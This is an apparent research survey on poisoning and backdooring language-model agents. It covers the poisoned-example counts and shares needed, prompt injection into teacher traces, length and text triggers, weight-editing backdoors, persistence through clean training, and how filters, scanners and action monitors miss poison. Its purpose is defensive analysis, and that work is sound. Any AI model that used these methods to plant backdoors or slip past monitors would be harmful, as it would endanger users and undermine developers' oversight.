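With only 13 clean models tested, the scanner's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Using the scanner doesn't require knowing the trigger or the exact behaviour, but its last step uses different measures for fixed replies and insecure code. Other behaviours, such as slanted answers, would need their own measures. Microsoft notes that the scanner works best on fixed replies and recommends it as one part of a broader defence.

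Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, which makes the backdoor easier for the scanner to detect. Contrast examples that resemble the trigger should reduce this advantage, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their method might miss a very narrow trigger. They don't compare different poison shares in their main results.

Dilution could affect detection if it reduces memorisation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised poison in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of it. Their training mixtures were 90% Alpaca data, with triggered examples making up about 5%. But their triggers were kinds of request instead of fixed strings, which could equally explain the weak evidence. Telling the two explanations apart would require training the same backdoor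 at several shares of poisoned data.

### Whether test models are realistic

Researchers often evaluate detection methods on model organisms trained only or almost only on the targeted behaviour. If general data removes the traces that a method relies on, its success rate on these models will overstate how well it works on models trained on mixed data. Later studies that reuse the models have the same problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that researchers studying activation differences later tested their methods on the same narrowly trained models.

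*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while ensuring the model still learns the intended behaviour. It also finds that broad training of the kind that turns a pretrained model into an assistant leaves little or no readable trace. Similarly, when Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a trigger's meaning from a known behaviour, their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

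At least one detection method still works on diluted backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. The reference model should also learn the changes caused by general data, so the remaining differences should come mainly from the backdoor. The method ranks groups of prompts by how suspicious they are. Its rankings scored between 0.32 and 0.74 on their four diluted backdoors, where 1 means that the most relevant groups fill the top ten places in the right order and a random order scores about 0.02.

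The test was somewhat favourable to detection, because the researchers had specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They expected any large collection of user requests to contain similar prompts, which is more plausible for a trigger such as affection for a book series than for an invented code word.

Among these detection tests, only the web-text experiment reports results at several poison shares, and its models had learned false facts without a trigger. The tool-calling sweep could extend the evidence with little extra work, because it already produced 63 working backdoors with different mixtures. Pallakonda and colleagues ran their detectors only on the main models. Applying high-temperature probing and the weight comparison to the sweep's backdoored models would show whether either signal fades as the number of clean examples grows. These tests would cover only poison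 shares of about 19% and above, since no agent in the sweep learned the backdoor at a lower share.

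## Which attackers control the mixture

A poison share of 19% or more is realistic only for attackers who control most of the training data. Someone who trains a model with the German backdoor and then uploads it can choose any mixture. An annotator who writes 50 German answers for another company's dataset may never learn how large the dataset is. Someone who posts such answers on the web can't know whether a developer will collect them.

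| Attacker | Chooses | Doesn't control | Matching experiment | Unrealistic poison shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of model weights | N, B, the kinds of clean example, their order and the training settings | What users train the model on afterwards | Any mixture, followed by clean fine-tuning | None |
| Contributor or contractor who supplies fine-tuning data | N, before any filtering | Usually B, the order and the training settings | A fixed N with widely varying B | 50%, and 5% in a large dataset |
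| Someone who tampers with websites or tools that an agent uses while collecting training data | What the agent encounters | How many poisoned examples result and pass the filters | Collection in a tampered environment, then filtering and training | 50%, and 5% unless much of the collection passes through the tampered pages or tools |
| Someone who plants text on the web | The text and how much of it to post | Selection, order and all later training | A fixed number of documents in growing amounts of pretraining text, then clean training | 5% and 50%, and usually 0.1% |

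A poisoned share is unrealistic when the attacker couldn't supply the number of examples it implies. One annotator could write 50 examples, which is 5% of a set of 1,000, but probably not the 5,000 needed for the same share of a set of 100,000. In a pretraining corpus of 10 trillion tokens, even 0.1% is 10 billion tokens. A contractor who supplies an entire dataset is more like a publisher than an annotator, because the contractor also chooses how many clean examples to include.

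### Contributors of fine-tuning data

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied three ways to poison AI agents that learn from traces, which record what an earlier agent saw and did at each step. The attacker's goal was to make the agent send a user's private information to an outside server.

In the first threat model, the attacker supplies some of the traces. The researchers tested it on customer-service tasks that require tools (τ-Bench) and on web navigation (WebArena). The percentages are relative to the clean examples.

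| Task | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Poisoned relative to clean | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4,000 | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Tool use | 4,000 | 80 | 2% | 1% |
| Tool use | 4,000 | 100 | 2.5% | 97% |
| Web navigation | 45,000 | 225 | 0.5% | Just above zero |
| Web navigation | 45,000 | 454 | 1% | 99% |

The larger dataset needed more poisoned examples but a smaller share. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dilution, because the two settings also differ in task and trigger. In web navigation at 5% poison, replacing one trigger with another of similar length was enough to reduce the ASR from 98% to 8%. The sudden rise between 80 and 100 examples may also be less exact than it looks, because agents trained on identical mixtures differed so much in the tool-calling sweep.

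A data supplier could plausibly contribute 100 or 454 traces. The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who monitored only task success would have no reason to suspect the supplier.

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a data provider who can add a few examples but can't choose the training settings or change the weights. The trigger is the length of the input, so the text itself contains nothing suspicious. As few as 90 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, and a single contributor could supply that many.

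Clean data might weaken a backdoor triggered by length more than one triggered by an invented code word. Any clean example that is long enough contains the trigger and a normal answer, just as ordinary questions about volcanoes do when the trigger is the topic of volcanoes. The protection would depend on the number of long clean examples.

The attacker doesn't always need access to the finished model. Wen and colleagues describe how an ordinary conversation can grow until it activates the backdoor, and the model then makes a tool call that leaks private information. They present this as a proof of concept and note that it is less of a threat where a person must approve such calls.

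### Tampering with an agent's surroundings

Developers often have a strong "teacher" model use websites and tools, then train a smaller model on the teacher's traces. In another threat model from *Malice in Agentland*, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, without ever touching the dataset. If the teacher follows those instructions, its misbehaviour becomes a training example.

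The tool-use setting had 200 poisoned examples among 4,000, and web navigation had 1,242 among 54,000. The web examples had passed two rounds of checks by other models, which described each trace's goal and judged whether the trace made sense.

| Task | Poison share | Obeyed the hidden instructions before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 5% | 17% | 100% |
| Web navigation | 2.3% | 41% | 92% |

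The hidden instructions also served as the trigger in the test, so part of the effect is ordinary prompt injection, in which a model follows commands embedded in the material it reads. The rates before fine-tuning measure this part. Training on the teacher's traces made the smaller models much more likely to follow the hidden instructions.

The poisoned shares are harder to transfer to a real attack than the success rates, because Boisvert and colleagues controlled how often the teacher encountered tampered content. An outsider with one website would poison far fewer traces if the teacher visited thousands of sites, but might poison 5% of the traces if the teacher relied on one compromised tool.

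### Text planted on the web

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining text. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a fixed harmful command.

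Their headline success rate of about 92% counts a prompt as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and an attacker may need only one success. It isn't comparable with most other ASR figures, which use one attempt per prompt. The table also shows what the 32-attempt rate would be if every prompt had the same chance of success, s, on each attempt:

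1 − (1 − s)^32.

| Model and trigger | At least one success in 32 attempts | Average success per attempt | Expected in 32 attempts if all prompts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, ordinary text | 13.1% | 0.7% | 20% |
| 1.7B, ordinary text | 51.9% | 10.9% | 98% |
| 4B, ordinary text | 92.7% | 50.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 4B, rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% | 44% |

The observed success rates over 32 attempts are lower than expected from the average success rate because successes were concentrated in certain prompts and training runs. Repeated attempts therefore help the attacker less than they would if successes were spread evenly.

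The choice of trigger also affects what the attacker has to control. An ordinary-text trigger can appear in a user's own request, but an attacker who uses a rare string has to get it into the text the agent reads. Even the largest model ran the command in fewer than one in 50 attempts with the rare string.

The 0.1% poison share here amounted to 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, a share of 0.0005%, with the rare string and the 4B model. The command appeared at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the 0.1% share. A share of 0.01% gave 0.8%, so the difference between the two lower shares is probably noise. Each figure comes from a single run.

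These low-share runs can't separate the effects of N and p, because the total amount of text stayed the same. They do show that we shouldn't assume an attacker can control an agent with 250 documents, the number that taught Souly and colleagues' models to produce gibberish. Ten times as many had only a slight effect here, although the behaviour, trigger and later training all differed from theirs.

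### Whether later clean training removes a backdoor

Only the publisher knows the last training data a model saw before its release, and a user may fine-tune the model again afterwards. In the remaining threat model from *Malice in Agentland*, a developer downloads a backdoored model and trains it on clean data. Boisvert and colleagues started with models they had poisoned at rates of 50% for tool use and 25% for web navigation.

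For tool use, training on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples left the attack success rate above 90%. For web navigation, the rate stayed at 100% after training on a clean version of the poisoned dataset. This clean data closely resembled the poisoned examples but didn't contain the trigger, so nothing in it contradicted the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues' agents went through much more training on clean data. Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples in five passes, followed by preference learning and reinforcement learning. For the 4B model with the ordinary-text trigger, the 32-attempt success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference learning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning, it averaged only 30% because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests, so testing only the pretrained model would have underestimated the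 backdoor.

Safety training may not remove a backdoor either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work in which Anthropic tried several kinds and none worked.

These results seem to contradict Souly and colleagues, who used 100,000 general examples to almost erase a backdoor. The strength of the original poisoning may explain part of the difference. Their backdoor came from a small number of poisoned examples, while the backdoors that persisted came from poison shares of 25% or more, or from about half a million documents. However, a large amount of poison doesn't guarantee persistence. When Hu and colleagues wrote the poisoned documents in a different way, at the same 0.1% share, the final success rate for the 4B model was only 3.2%.

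Developers therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded model on a few thousand clean examples will make it safe.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Earlier work suggested that larger models are more vulnerable to data poisoning. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly.

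Hu and colleagues' pretraining results also suggest that larger models learn backdoors more easily. All their models saw the same amount of text and the same share of poison, so the comparison isolates size better than one in which larger models also train on more data. With the ordinary-text trigger, the worst 4B run had a higher 32-attempt success rate (87.9%) than the best 1.7B run (83.5%), but with the rare string, the ranges overlapped. The trend is consistent with Gu and colleagues' biography experiments, whose fitted formula implies that a 4B model can learn facts roughly nine times as rare as those a 0.6B model can learn.

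For agent traces, model size affected the ASR only between the smallest model and the rest. With 200 poisoned examples in the tool-use setting, the ASR was 47% for a model with 3 billion parameters and between 99% and 100% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Any further increase in vulnerability can't be measured when the ASR is already close to 100%, so a comparison at 80 or 100 examples would be more informative.

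In other recent work, larger models weren't consistently more vulnerable in *PoisonForge* or *PoisonBench*, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor the model at every size in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiment. Size doesn't protect a model, but whether it increases the risk seems to depend on the behaviour and on how close the number of poisoned examples is to the threshold.

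### Demonstrations and attacks in use

All these poisoning results come from researchers who attacked models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves. The results show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone does it. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

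A publisher may not need poisoned data to implant a backdoor. Microsoft researchers demonstrated a technique called Lazarus that does it by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, with no retraining. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft hasn't seen attackers use it. The technique works for anyone who can change the stored weights, including someone who breaks into a developer's storage. Inspecting the training data can't reveal such an attack because it uses no poisoned examples.

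By contrast, attackers did compromise the ordinary software around AI agents in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that two releases of a Microsoft package for building agents contained code that stole passwords and access keys. The package had about 190,000 downloads a month and continued to work normally. The attack didn't involve training data or a model. Attackers may choose this route partly because they don't have to wait for a developer to train on poisoned examples or for a trigger to appear.

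### Defences at the data supply

Adding clean data and removing poisoned data can lower the poison share by the same amount, yet the two can have very different effects. Suppose a set of 10,000 examples includes 100 poisoned ones. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama results gives these estimates.

| Action | Poisoned examples left | Total examples | Poison share | Predicted ASR |
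|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 86% |
| Add 90,000 general examples | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 86% |
| Remove 90 poisoned examples | 10 | 9,910 | 0.1% | 11% |

The figures are rough, but the contrast follows from the near-constant count. Dilution also makes training more expensive and poisoned examples harder to find by sampling. It protects best when the new data pairs inputs containing the trigger with normal answers, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't add such examples deliberately.

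Hu and colleagues argue that filters must catch almost all the poison. Whether they must depends on how far the attacker can exceed the number of documents the attack needs. In the gibberish experiment, 250 documents worked and 100 didn't, so removing 60% of the 250 would have been enough to stop the attack. If the attacker had added 500,000 documents, a filter that caught 99% would still leave 5,000. An attacker who expects a filter can also add more poison, if their route into the data allows it.

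Existing safety filters did poorly on Boisvert and colleagues' directly poisoned traces. The best of four caught less than 8% of the poisoned examples and flagged more than half of the clean tool-use examples because they contained addresses and card numbers. One filter caught 69% of the poisoned web traces from the tampered environment and flagged no clean ones. That would still leave nearly 400 poisoned examples. In the direct-poisoning test, the attack first had an effect at 225 examples and worked almost every time at 454, but that test used a different trigger, so the remaining risk is uncertain.

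Provenance records help reviewers find other poisoned examples once they have found one. If a reviewer finds one poisoned example among 100,000 and the record shows that its contributor supplied 300, the reviewer can check those 300 first. Without a record, the reviewer might have to search the whole dataset. For pretraining, Hu and colleagues suggest favouring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight.

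A saved copy of the training data also helps after an incident. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, which starts from harmful code that a model wrote and searches the fine-tuning data for the examples that taught the model to write it. In tests on more than a million Python files, it missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned examples, and removing the files it identified brought the ASR close to zero. It took about 47 seconds per case. Someone has to notice a harmful output before the search can begin, so the tool can't prevent the first one.

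A limit on the data accepted from one source should be a number of examples rather than a share of the dataset, for the same reason that a cap on the overall poison share is a poor safeguard. With a limit of 20 examples per contributor, someone who wanted to add 100 would need at least five accounts. How well the limit works depends on how well the developer checks who owns those accounts. It offers no protection when a developer buys the whole dataset from one supplier.

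Deduplication, which removes repeated or nearly identical examples, lowers N if the poison consists of copies. It could also reveal some poison that comes with contrast examples. In Boisvert and colleagues' web dataset, each poisoned example was an altered copy of a clean example that stayed in the set. A search for near-identical inputs followed by different actions might find such pairs, but it would probably also find many innocent ones. Deduplication can't replace other checks, because poisoned examples don't have to resemble one another.

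Microsoft recommends comparing every downloaded checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few sets of weights. A backdoor learned from poisoned examples may look more like ordinary fine-tuning, so passing this check wouldn't rule one out. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gives no detection or false-alarm rates for its proposal to have AI agents audit weights.

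Boisvert and colleagues tested a different weight-based method on their backdoored models. It detected every attack but also flagged 97% of normal tool-use tasks and all normal web tasks. They attribute the false alarms to calibration data that differed from the test tasks, so an auditor needs normal examples from the model's actual use.

The accuracy of a monitor that checks an agent's actions also varies with the task. As a monitor for Boisvert and colleagues' agents, GPT-5 mini flagged every malicious web action and no normal ones. On the tool-use tasks, it flagged none of the malicious actions and 89% of the normal ones. A developer therefore has to test a monitor on both malicious and normal actions from the agent's own tasks before relying on it.
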